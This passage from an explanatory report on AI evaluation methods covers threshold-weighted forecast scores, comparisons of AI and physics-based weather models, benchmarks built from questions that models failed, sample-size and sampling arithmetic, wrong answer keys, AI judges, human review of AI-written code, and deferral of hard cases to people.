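Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and y is the actual temperature. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y was at most z, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up a Brier score for every possible threshold z. The threshold-weighted version is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight w now depends on the threshold z, not on the actual temperature y. An evaluator interested in extreme heat can set w to 1 above 40°C and 0 below. A day that reaches only 30°C still counts, because a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of passing 41°C receives a penalty of 0.3², or 0.09, at that threshold. Exaggerating the chance of extreme heat therefore worsens the forecaster's score on cooler days, and the score stays proper.

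Lerch and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 10,000 random outcomes. One forecast used all the available information, and another always gave the long-run distribution. A deliberately bad "extremist" forecast was the best forecast plus 2.5 standard deviations.

| Forecast | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | twCRPS for high values, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
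| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scores best when only the highest outcomes count, but comes last by a wide margin on the threshold-weighted score. Counting only the highest outcomes is most misleading when outcomes are hard to predict. When they were more predictable, the best forecast also scored best on the extreme outcomes alone.

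The threshold-weighted score gives nearly the same result for the other two forecasts. In simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at telling which of two forecasts was closer to the truth. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that these simulations leave out the case where weighting helps most, when one forecast is better in the region of interest and worse elsewhere. Model A and Model B differ in this way.

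Choosing cases by what a system predicted isn't safe either. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines a weather agency with a cheap forecasting system and an expensive one whose staff see the cheap system's forecasts first. The agency will keep the expensive system only if it is better at predicting heavy rain. If the agency scores only the hours in which either system forecasts at least 20 mm, the expensive system's staff can forecast exactly 20 mm, which ensures the hour is scored, whenever they expect that to beat the cheap forecast. If it scores only the hours in which the cheap system forecasts at least 20 mm, that system's developers can prevent any hour from being scored by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. Taggart's solution is a version of squared error that weights thresholds, as the twCRPS does, and works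 for forecasts that consist of a single number.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Traditional weather models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from past weather data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, a leading physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The researchers divided the world's land into a grid and, for each calendar month, found the most extreme values in each cell from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, counting each cell and time separately.

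Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over the whole year, but for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The AI models underestimated both the heat of hot records and the cold of cold ones. Their errors grew as the weather went further beyond the old record, as if the most extreme values in their training data loosely limited what they could predict.

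Zhang and colleagues had chosen these cases by outcome, and they knew about the forecaster's dilemma. So they also compared how the models traded missed records against false alarms, and examined a smaller set of cases in which both HRES and GraphCast predicted a record. HRES still performed better.

In June, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, reached a different conclusion about the same four models in the same year. They converted each forecast into probabilities based on what had happened when the model made similar forecasts, then scored these with the twCRPS. GraphCast beat HRES on every type of monthly record at every lead time they tested.

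This method measures how much information a forecast contains, not whether its number is right. If a model always predicted 38°C before a 41°C record, an expert who knew this could correct for it, but someone who simply read the forecast would underestimate the heat.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) explains much of the disagreement. It compared HRES with three AI models for 2022. Its published rates imply the following for every 100 heat records, with all lead times combined.

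| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES predicts the most records but also raises by far the most false alarms. A score limited to actual records ignores the false alarms, so HRES does best on it. Taggart's weighted error penalizes false alarms more than missed records. A model that predicts one degree above the record when the temperature ends up one degree below it gets three times the penalty it would get for the opposite mistake. On this score, HRES did worse than all the AI models at longer lead times.

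Which model is better therefore depends on how bad a missed record is compared with a false alarm. For every 100 heat records, HRES catches 26 more than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. HRES is the better choice for someone who considers a missed record more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, as an emergency service might.

All these comparisons use models that give a single number. Many such AI models learn by minimising squared error, which trains them to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and that average is rarely extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) instead compares ensembles, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts of the same weather. The share of forecasts that pass a threshold is used as the probability of passing it. The researchers set their thresholds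 beforehand, using temperatures from 1979 to 2017, and scored every case, whether or not a record was broken.

The AI ensembles did better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble at every lead time. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

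The Brier scores are stronger evidence than the figures for missed records, which count only records that happened. An ensemble with far too wide a spread would therefore miss few of them. A simple statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's misses to 9–16%, as low as the AI ensembles'. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, with only 72 occurring for every 100 it predicted, and its Brier score was still worse than the AI ensembles'.

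Wessel and colleagues studied only heat over land in 2022, not cold, wind, rain or tropical cyclones, and the European Centre has since upgraded its ensemble. The result also depends on which estimate of the actual weather the researchers use. Two standard reconstructions of 2022 contain 795,818 and 622,799 heat records, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI ensembles were clearly better when judged against the first, but against the second, the physics ensemble predicted records better at some lead times. The AI ensembles were again better, by 7–19%, when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

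Both sides are partly right. AI models that forecast a single number predict too few records, so anyone who takes their forecasts at face value will miss many. Zhang and colleagues thought AI ensembles would probably have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, but for heat in 2022 the AI ensembles did better than the physics ensemble.

### Choosing by what is known beforehand

If an evaluator scored only the BoardSafety cases with missing information, a model that always reported something missing would get full marks despite being useless. The test also needs similar cases in which nothing is missing. Likewise, an evaluator who tests an X-ray model on collapsed lungs should also count its false alarms on healthy lungs.

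The safest features for selecting cases are those someone could know before seeing the answer, such as document length, medical specialty or the estimated time for a repair. The NOHARM cases meet this standard because doctors had referred them to specialists before any model saw them. The hard stratum in the worked example also meets it, as long as someone sorts the cases by human accuracy before testing the models.

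Past failures are still useful for finding features to use when selecting test cases. For example, an evaluator who notices that a model misses collapsed lungs without chest drains can gather a fresh sample of X-rays without drains, whether or not the model did well on them.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Makers of difficult benchmarks often keep only the questions that current models get wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes building Humanity's Last Exam this way. Experts wrote questions in more than a hundred subjects, and the organisers first tried each one on several models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question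 passed only if no more than one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Human reviewers then reduced these to a public set of 2,500 and a private set.

The four models named above scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam, which the organisers say is "partially by design". The worked example shows how strongly test design can affect scores. Suppose a new test contains only the items that one of the two models failed, and that the models' mistakes are unrelated within each stratum.

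| Items in the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| The 58 that Model A failed | 0% | 84% |
| The 74 that Model B failed | 88% | 0% |

The result depends almost entirely on which model did the filtering. Filtering with both models would treat them equally but leave only about nine items.

A filtering model's score can also rise even if the model hasn't improved. If Model A's 58 mistakes were pure bad luck, it would get 72% of the same items right on a second try. Real models tend to repeat many of their mistakes, so they would score somewhere between zero and 72%. Humanity's Last Exam attributes the filtering models' above-zero scores to this kind of luck, and warns that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

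The exam was still hard for models that weren't used to filter its questions. DeepSeek R1, from the same period, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. GPT-5, released later, scored 25.3%. Different models often fail the same questions, so filtering with several models also finds questions that are hard for others.

Filtering for cases that models fail is a good way to find weaknesses and leave room for future models to improve. It can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, and it makes comparisons between the models used for filtering and newer ones unfair. Humanity's First Exam, which kept questions that at least one model had failed, has a milder form of the problem. Filtering also tends to collect questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail.

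Benchmark makers could solve much of this by keeping a random tenth of the questions the models got right and counting each one ten times. The weighted score would then estimate accuracy on everything the contributors submitted. Without such a sample, no weighting can recover that figure, because the test leaves out all the questions the models got right.

### How many hard cases are enough?

A hundred hard cases leave a lot of room for luck. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

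√(a(1 − a) / n)

where a is the accuracy and n is the number of cases. For Model A's 60% on 100 hard cases, it is 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide in each direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many cases.

Comparing two models can take many more cases. Suppose the weaker model gets 60% of hard cases right, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the other model's lead at the usual 5% significance level.

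| True lead on hard cases | Hard cases needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 80 |
| 10 points | about 350 |
| 5 points | about 1,500 |
| 2 points | about 9,300 |

These numbers apply when the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Fewer cases are enough if both models take the same test and tend to fail the same cases, because the shared failures cancel out in the comparison.

Cases count for less when they resemble one another. If a test asks five questions about each of 20 documents, and the correlation between results on the same document is 0.5, its 100 questions are worth only about 33 independent ones. The general formula is

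effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation within a group. The same caution applies to the 162,751 heat records in 2020, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for days. Zhang and colleagues reran their comparison with only the largest record per cell each month, and HRES still led at almost all lead times. That removes most of the repetition over time, but not between neighbouring cells.

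### How to divide the tests between strata

An evaluator who can run only 1,000 tests can get a more precise estimate by including a larger share of hard cases than occurs naturally. Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate Model A's rate of undetected errors, which is 33.8 per 1,000 cases. With the natural mix of 900 routine and 100 hard tests, the standard error is 3.9 per 1,000. With 243 routine and 757 hard tests, it drops to 1.6. Reaching that precision with the natural mix would take about 5,800 tests.

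The split comes from a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It gives more tests to strata that have more influence on the final figure and whose results vary more from case to case. To estimate undetected errors, each stratum's share of the tests should be proportional to

f × (1 − d) × √(a(1 − a))

where f is how often that kind of case comes up, and d is the detection rate. For Model A, this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.14, or 0.0126, for routine cases and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.49, or 0.0392, for hard ones. Hard cases therefore get 76% of the tests, although they are only 10% of the work.

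The evaluator then has to restore the natural mix when calculating overall accuracy. Model A would get only about 69% of these 1,000 tests right, which is not a useful estimate of its everyday accuracy. Multiplying its accuracy on each stratum by that stratum's real share of the work and adding the products gives 94.2% again.

The best split depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To estimate Model A's average accuracy, only 28% of the tests should be hard cases. The share for each stratum should also be divided by the square root of its cost per test. If a hard case costs four times as much to test as a routine one, the best share of hard tests for estimating undetected errors falls from 76% to 61%.

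The rule requires the accuracies that the test is supposed to measure, but a small pilot test can supply rough values, which are usually good enough. Giving each stratum half of the tests would bring the standard error to 1.8, close to the best possible 1.6. An even split also suits Model B, for which the ideal share of hard tests is 60%. The difference between the two models' undetected errors is 4.9 times its standard error with an even split, compared with 2.4 times with the natural mix.

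These figures leave out uncertainty in the detection rates. If the 20% rate on hard cases came from watching people check 50 wrong answers, uncertainty about that rate alone would add a standard error of about 2.3 per 1,000. So beyond a certain point, observing more people is a better use of money than running more tests of the model.

### When a model makes no mistakes

A model with a perfect test score may still fail on other cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An evaluator who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n.

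DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 42 of the one-to-four-hour tasks in Vals AI's archive of SWE-bench Verified results. By this rule, it could still fail up to about 7% of similar tasks. After 100 hard cases without a failure, the limit would be 3%. To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 hard cases, an evaluator would need about 3,000 without a failure.

### When an evaluator searches many strata

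Breaking results into many strata helps evaluators find real weaknesses but also raises the risk of false alarms. Suppose a model is equally good on 50 strata, and an evaluator tests each for an unusually low score at the 5% level. On average, two or three strata will be flagged by chance, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 92%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of strata, which sets the level for each at 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but an evaluator needs nearly three times as many cases per stratum to get a confidence interval of the same width. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Wessel and colleagues used it when they compared AI and physics ensembles across 420 combinations of model, score, threshold and lead time. All 420 differences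 remained significant, but the combinations overlap, so they aren't 420 separate pieces of evidence.

An evaluator can also search one set of cases for groups where the AI seems weak, then test it on new cases from those groups. The new cases give a fairer estimate of how bad the weakness is, but both sets need enough hard cases.

### Rare dangers and self-driving cars

For very rare failures, even thousands of ordinary tests may be too few. In the United States, there is a little over one road death for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe, and a software update could make the result out of date.

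Developers can instead test the software in a simulator that produces dangerous situations much more often than real roads do. A method called importance sampling then corrects for the difference. It estimates the real crash rate as

(1/n) × sum of p(x) / q(x) over all runs that end in a crash

where n is the number of runs, p(x) is how often situation x occurs on real roads, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the simulator.

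Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters on real roads, and the self-driving car crashes in 2% of these cases and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then two per million encounters, so observing 100 crashes would take about 50 million encounters. If a simulator makes half of all encounters dangerous, 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Counting each one as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a crash corrects for the extra dangerous encounters and gives the right rate with 5,000 times fewer runs.

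Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a more elaborate version in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments, then tested a real automated car among them on closed tracks. They reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

The same method could help with other AI tests. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built a program that predicts from an item's demands whether a model will get it right. An evaluator could use it to pick more of the items the model seems likely to fail. This avoids the problem of choosing items by their outcomes, because the prediction is made before the model answers and the weights restore the natural mix of items.

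Importance sampling works badly when the evaluator is wrong about which situations are dangerous. In the driving example, a crash in an ordinary encounter would count as 0.9999/0.5, or about two crashes. One such crash in 10,000 runs would make the estimated crash rate about 100 times higher. If such crashes were rare, most sets of 10,000 runs would contain none, and the estimate would look precise but be far too low. The weights also depend on knowing how often each situation occurs on real roads, which is hardest to measure for the rarest situations.

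## How can answers be scored when people cannot check them?

Collecting more hard cases helps only if someone can tell which answers are right. Evaluators score an output against an answer or outcome called the ground truth, which tends to be least certain on the cases that most deserve extra weight.

### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10% of a test's hard items. A system that answers every item correctly will then score about 90%. If wrong answers never happen to match a wrong key, a system with true accuracy a scores

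a × (1 − e)

where e is the share of items with a wrong key. Model A's 60% on hard cases becomes 54% and Model B's 80% becomes 72%, so the comparison between them hardly suffers. Better systems are harder to judge. A model that scores 88% on 100 such items has apparently failed 12, but about ten of those are errors in the key and only two are real. Nobody can tell which two without checking all 12. A model that scores 97% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it memorised them.

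Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of wrong answer keys in a test. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the organisers keep only the ones a model fails. If the model solves 80% of the 950 sound questions, it fails the other 190 and nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, so about 21% of the questions in the finished test have wrong keys. If it solves 90%, the share rises to about 34%.

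The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam filtered their questions this way. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, AI models attempted the question repeatedly, and in-house experts made the final decision, certifying 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts then proposed repairs to faulty questions, which led to another 1,143 being certified, for a total of 1,811. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

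Some repairs changed only the explanation printed with the answer, which doesn't affect scores. Judging by how the models' scores changed, about a quarter of the text-only questions needed a repair to the question or the answer. For example, the answer key for one medical question gave the wrong part of the brain as the source of paralysis in a nerve that moves the eye.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
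|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Scores rose by 8 to 12 points, but the seven models in the full comparison kept the same order, apart from a broken tie. The errors had distorted the models' scores much more than their ranking.

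AI models helped to find the errors and suggest corrections, so some of the new answer keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give, which would raise every model's score. However, experts made the final decisions, and there is no sign that the researchers, who work at Alibaba, favoured their company's model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained 8.2 points, about as much as the others.

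Zhai and colleagues tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where reviewers can usually settle which answer is right. Most of the doubtful questions in engineering and the humanities stayed uncertain. If a model gets half of the certified questions right, its true accuracy on all 2,500 could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Leaving out the uncertain questions removes this uncertainty from the score but tilts the test towards subjects where answers are easy to check.

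Wrong keys also hide failures on easy tests. Once models score about 95% on a benchmark, developers tend to blame the remaining mistakes on the key and move on to a harder one. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether the keys were to blame. They gave several models samples of questions from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys, removed badly written questions, and called the results platinum benchmarks.

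| Benchmark | Mistakes per model, original | Mistakes per model, cleaned | Share of mistakes due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic stories) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

The developers' excuse was mostly right for HotpotQA but mostly wrong for the last two tests. Almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", and most models answered that "it" was the pen. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

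These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not make the same mistakes. The cleaning method also misses any faulty question where every model's answer matches the answer key.

Rechecking more of one model's answers than another's can reverse a comparison between them. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) compared models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, on mathematics problems. When a program checked final answers against the answer key, the DeepSeek models scored 7.9 points lower than the Qwen models. Three AI judges then reviewed answers that the program might have wrongly rejected, and DeepSeek moved 6.9 points ahead. But the judges had reviewed 70 of DeepSeek's 75 rejected answers and only 24 of Qwen's 77. Reviewing only rejected answers can raise a model's score but never lower it, so it favours the model that gets more reviews.

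### Testing non-experts against experts

Researchers can test whether non-experts can judge an AI's work by using questions that experts have already answered. The non-experts work with the AI without seeing the experts' answers, which the researchers use only for scoring. This is called sandwiching because the AI's ability ideally lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. A checking method that works in these tests might also work on questions that no expert can answer.

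In an early test by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could chat with a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and found a less encouraging explanation. Many people may simply have answered when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none.

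That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right on 70% of the rest. Together they get 82% right, but the person accepts every mistake the model makes on the questions they can't answer. This may not explain all of Bowman and colleagues' results. In their other task, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time, and the number of messages made no clear difference.

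In the first of their own tests, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people use GPT-3.5 to answer hard two-choice questions. They got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%. People who also saw the model's arguments for both choices got 73%.

In the main experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answers and researched them online. Researching made people more confident in the answers, even wrong ones, and guidance from the model on what to research gave no overall advantage. The models were old and the methods simple, so better help might still work.

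Sandwiching also depends on experts being right, and Humanity's Last Exam shows how often expert-written answers can be wrong. Even a method that passes this test may fail on questions the experts cannot answer.

### Planted errors and later outcomes

An evaluator who plants an error in a correct output knows where it is. Evaluators can use planted errors to measure the share of errors reviewers catch. They can also use them to help estimate how many real errors remain, a method software engineers call error seeding. Suppose an evaluator plants 50 errors in a set of reports, and reviewers find 30 of them along with 12 real errors. They caught 60% of the planted errors, so if the real ones are equally easy to spot, the reports had about 20 real errors and about eight remain. If the real errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 30% of them, there were 40 and 28 remain.

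The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Yang and Hou mixed 100 answers they knew to be right or wrong with the 164 that three judges were reviewing. All three judges marked every known answer correctly, but they disagreed on 25 of the others. A program could already mark the known answers, so the judges' success on them was little evidence of how accurately they marked the disputed ones.

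For forecasts, evaluators can wait for the outcome, as Wessel and colleagues did with the weather, although records of the outcome may disagree.

Outcomes are less informative when people act on the AI's output. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient who then stays well, nobody knows whether the patient would have become ill without the treatment. A randomised study that silences some of the alerts can measure their average effect but doesn't show which ones were right.

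Some outcomes also take years to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. By the time the results are in, few people may still use the model that made the choice.

### Looking for contradictions

Consistency checks can find errors even when no one knows the correct answer. If a model gives a treatment a 60% chance of working and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance of failing, at least one of those numbers is off by at least five percentage points.

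The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate. Suppose a model answers every question twice, each question has one right answer, and the two answers conflict on 20% of the questions. At least one answer in each conflicting pair is wrong, so at least 10% of all the answers are wrong. Laban and colleagues' reversible edits are similar, because any difference from the original document after the edits are undone must be an error.

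Asking a model the same question again does not expose a mistake that it repeats. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes in Humanity's First Exam were consistent, so this check would expose few of them. Comparing different models can expose more, as it did for Vendrow and colleagues, but not the mistakes that all the models share.

### Can an AI do the marking?

Developers often have one language model mark another's answers because human marking is slow and expensive. *LiveBench* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo marked answers to competition mathematics problems and logic puzzles without an answer key, and its error rate was far too high on every task. *LiveBench* suggests that a model that struggles to solve a problem also struggles to recognise a wrong solution, unless the problem is hard to solve but easy to check.

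AI judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that weaker judges recognised right answers about as well as stronger ones but accepted many more wrong answers.

An AI judge can still score answers wrongly when it has an answer key. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), AI judges tend to follow their own beliefs when the key contradicts them. The judges applied the key reliably when it matched their beliefs, so they had understood the instructions. A judge with a mistaken belief may therefore accept an answer that repeats the mistake, even when the key is correct.

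Giving AI judges the source documents also helps. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges' F1 scores rose from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48 when they could see the source text. F1 combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its objections that are justified, and a perfect score is 1.

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of judge. In 73 of the 84 cases where the cheaper judge was confident but wrong, the median verdict of three language models repeated its error. On a set of health questions, the language models repeated 56% of another judge's errors, about twice the 28% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

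Evaluators can correct a score for a judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two rates into the estimate, separately for each stratum if necessary. The true positive rate, T, is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and the false positive rate, F, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The simplest correction of this kind is

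true accuracy = (share accepted − F) / (T − F)

Suppose Model A answers 60% of hard cases correctly and Model B answers 80%, and a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones on these cases. The judge will accept 73% of Model A's answers and 84% of Model B's, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 11. The formula that corrects for the judge's error rates recovers the true 60% and 80%. But if someone had measured the judge on routine cases, where it accepts only 10% of wrong answers, the formula would give 74% and 87%.

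The rates must therefore come from hard cases with trustworthy answers. Experts need to mark only a sample, but even that may be difficult, because *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human marks may no longer be reliable enough to test AI judges.

AI judges can do well when a person has decided what a good answer must contain. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI systems on questions about the European Union's AI Act, using an AI judge with set criteria. A human reviewer agreed with the judge in all 50 decisions sampled, although by the 3/n rule the two could disagree on up to 6% of decisions. The person who writes the criteria still has to get them right. The failures on two of the questions that systems failed most often may partly have reflected the annotator's preference for decisive answers.

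### What automatic tests leave out

Programs can score only the qualities that someone has written a test for. In August 2025, METR published a small comparison of automatic tests with full review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. These tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours. Claude's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time.

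METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, and none was ready to use. Four had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes, on average, to fix a submission that had passed.

In March 2026, METR followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, who decide what code their projects accept, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected these human-written changes, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24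 points lower than their automatic ones.

Full review isn't a perfect ground truth either, since the maintainers approved 68% of the code that their own projects had already accepted. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because the models had one attempt, while human developers get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now.

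SWE-bench Verified is also increasingly contaminated, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. A model can pass every automatic test by reproducing code memorised from its training data, which does not show that it could repair a new bug.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a similar gap in law. AI models took the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and GPT-4.1 achieved up to 88.4% accuracy when it could look up sources. But the examiners found that its written work had "invented a problem not present in the case". AI judges also marked the exam, and their marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

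### When people can no longer write the questions

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks will eventually stop working. A useful question must be too hard for the best models to answer reliably, have a definite answer, and take a person no more than reasonable effort to write. As models improve, questions have to get harder, until few people have the expertise to write or check them. Making questions longer or more complicated often adds ambiguity faster than real difficulty.

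They call the result the post-comprehension regime. It begins when people can't do at least one of four things: write questions that challenge the best models, verify a proposed answer, judge a long solution as a whole, or tell a hard question from an ambiguous one. The 689 questions that Zhai and colleagues couldn't settle suggest that parts of some tests are already in this regime.

The proposed remedy counts an answer as right if nobody proves it wrong, because checking one alleged mistake can be much easier than checking a whole solution. Someone who can't confirm that a 50-page proof is right may still see that one step doesn't follow. One model writes a question and its own answer, and another looks for faults in both. If neither is shown to be faulty, the second model answers the question, and the first must either accept that answer or point to a specific error. Other models vote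 on any dispute, and people decide when the vote isn't unanimous.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. The models' scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their results in three mathematics competitions. People had to settle only 61 claims in the main run. GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model at answering the questions, agreed with the human verdict on 93% of those claims, so judging a specific claim seems to take much less skill than solving the problem.

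The models that wrote the questions accepted without objection 1,201 of the 1,819 answers they received. No one else checked those answers, so a wrong answer counted as a success if the model that wrote the question missed the error. The wide range of models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, also makes the correlations look more impressive than they are.

Machine-checked proofs offer a stronger guarantee. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People can then know a theorem is true without being able to follow its proof.

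Marro and colleagues give three reasons why formal verification isn't enough. Much work can't be stated formally, and a formal statement may differ from what people meant. Checking substantial results also takes extensive human guidance, and having an AI write the formal proofs only raises the question of how to verify those proofs.

The third reason is the weakest because the need for human guidance may not last. Marro and colleagues themselves point out that AI systems for formal mathematics are improving rapidly.

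People can use a program to check an AI's formal proof without reading the proof or trusting the AI. They still need to trust the program and read the theorem and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

In mathematics, people can verify answers that they couldn't have found. They can also write questions that they can't answer, such as open problems. But open problems make an awkward benchmark, because there are few of them and nobody knows beforehand which ones can be solved. A model may fail to prove a conjecture because the conjecture is false.

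The other two reasons still apply to most of the work people hand over. Nobody can state formally what makes a treatment plan right for a patient or a legal argument persuasive. Even in software, the maintainers in METR's study rejected code for faults that no test covered. The critique method has a similar limit, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge, because it needs specific errors that a person can confirm. It therefore works best in mathematics and programming, where machine checking is already most useful.

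## Should the AI hand difficult cases back to people?

An AI can answer only the cases it will probably get right and pass the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral. This can raise the AI's own score while leaving more cases wrong overall, even though it seems sensible if people struggle to check the AI's answers to hard cases.

Suppose Model A defers all 100 hard cases to people. Its accuracy rises from 94.2% on all 1,000 cases to 98% on the 900 it still answers. But people working alone get only 30 of the hard cases right, compared with 62 when they check Model A's answers.

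| | Model A's accuracy on the cases it answers | Hard cases right in the end | All cases right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything, and people check | 94.2% | 62 of 100 | 960 of 1,000 |
| Defers the hard cases, and people check the rest | 98.0% | 30 of 100 | 928 of 1,000 |

Deferring the hard cases would help if they went to someone better at them than the AI. A specialist who solves 80% of them would bring the total solved to 978. Handing them back to the original users helps only if the AI gets fewer than about 26% of the hard cases right.

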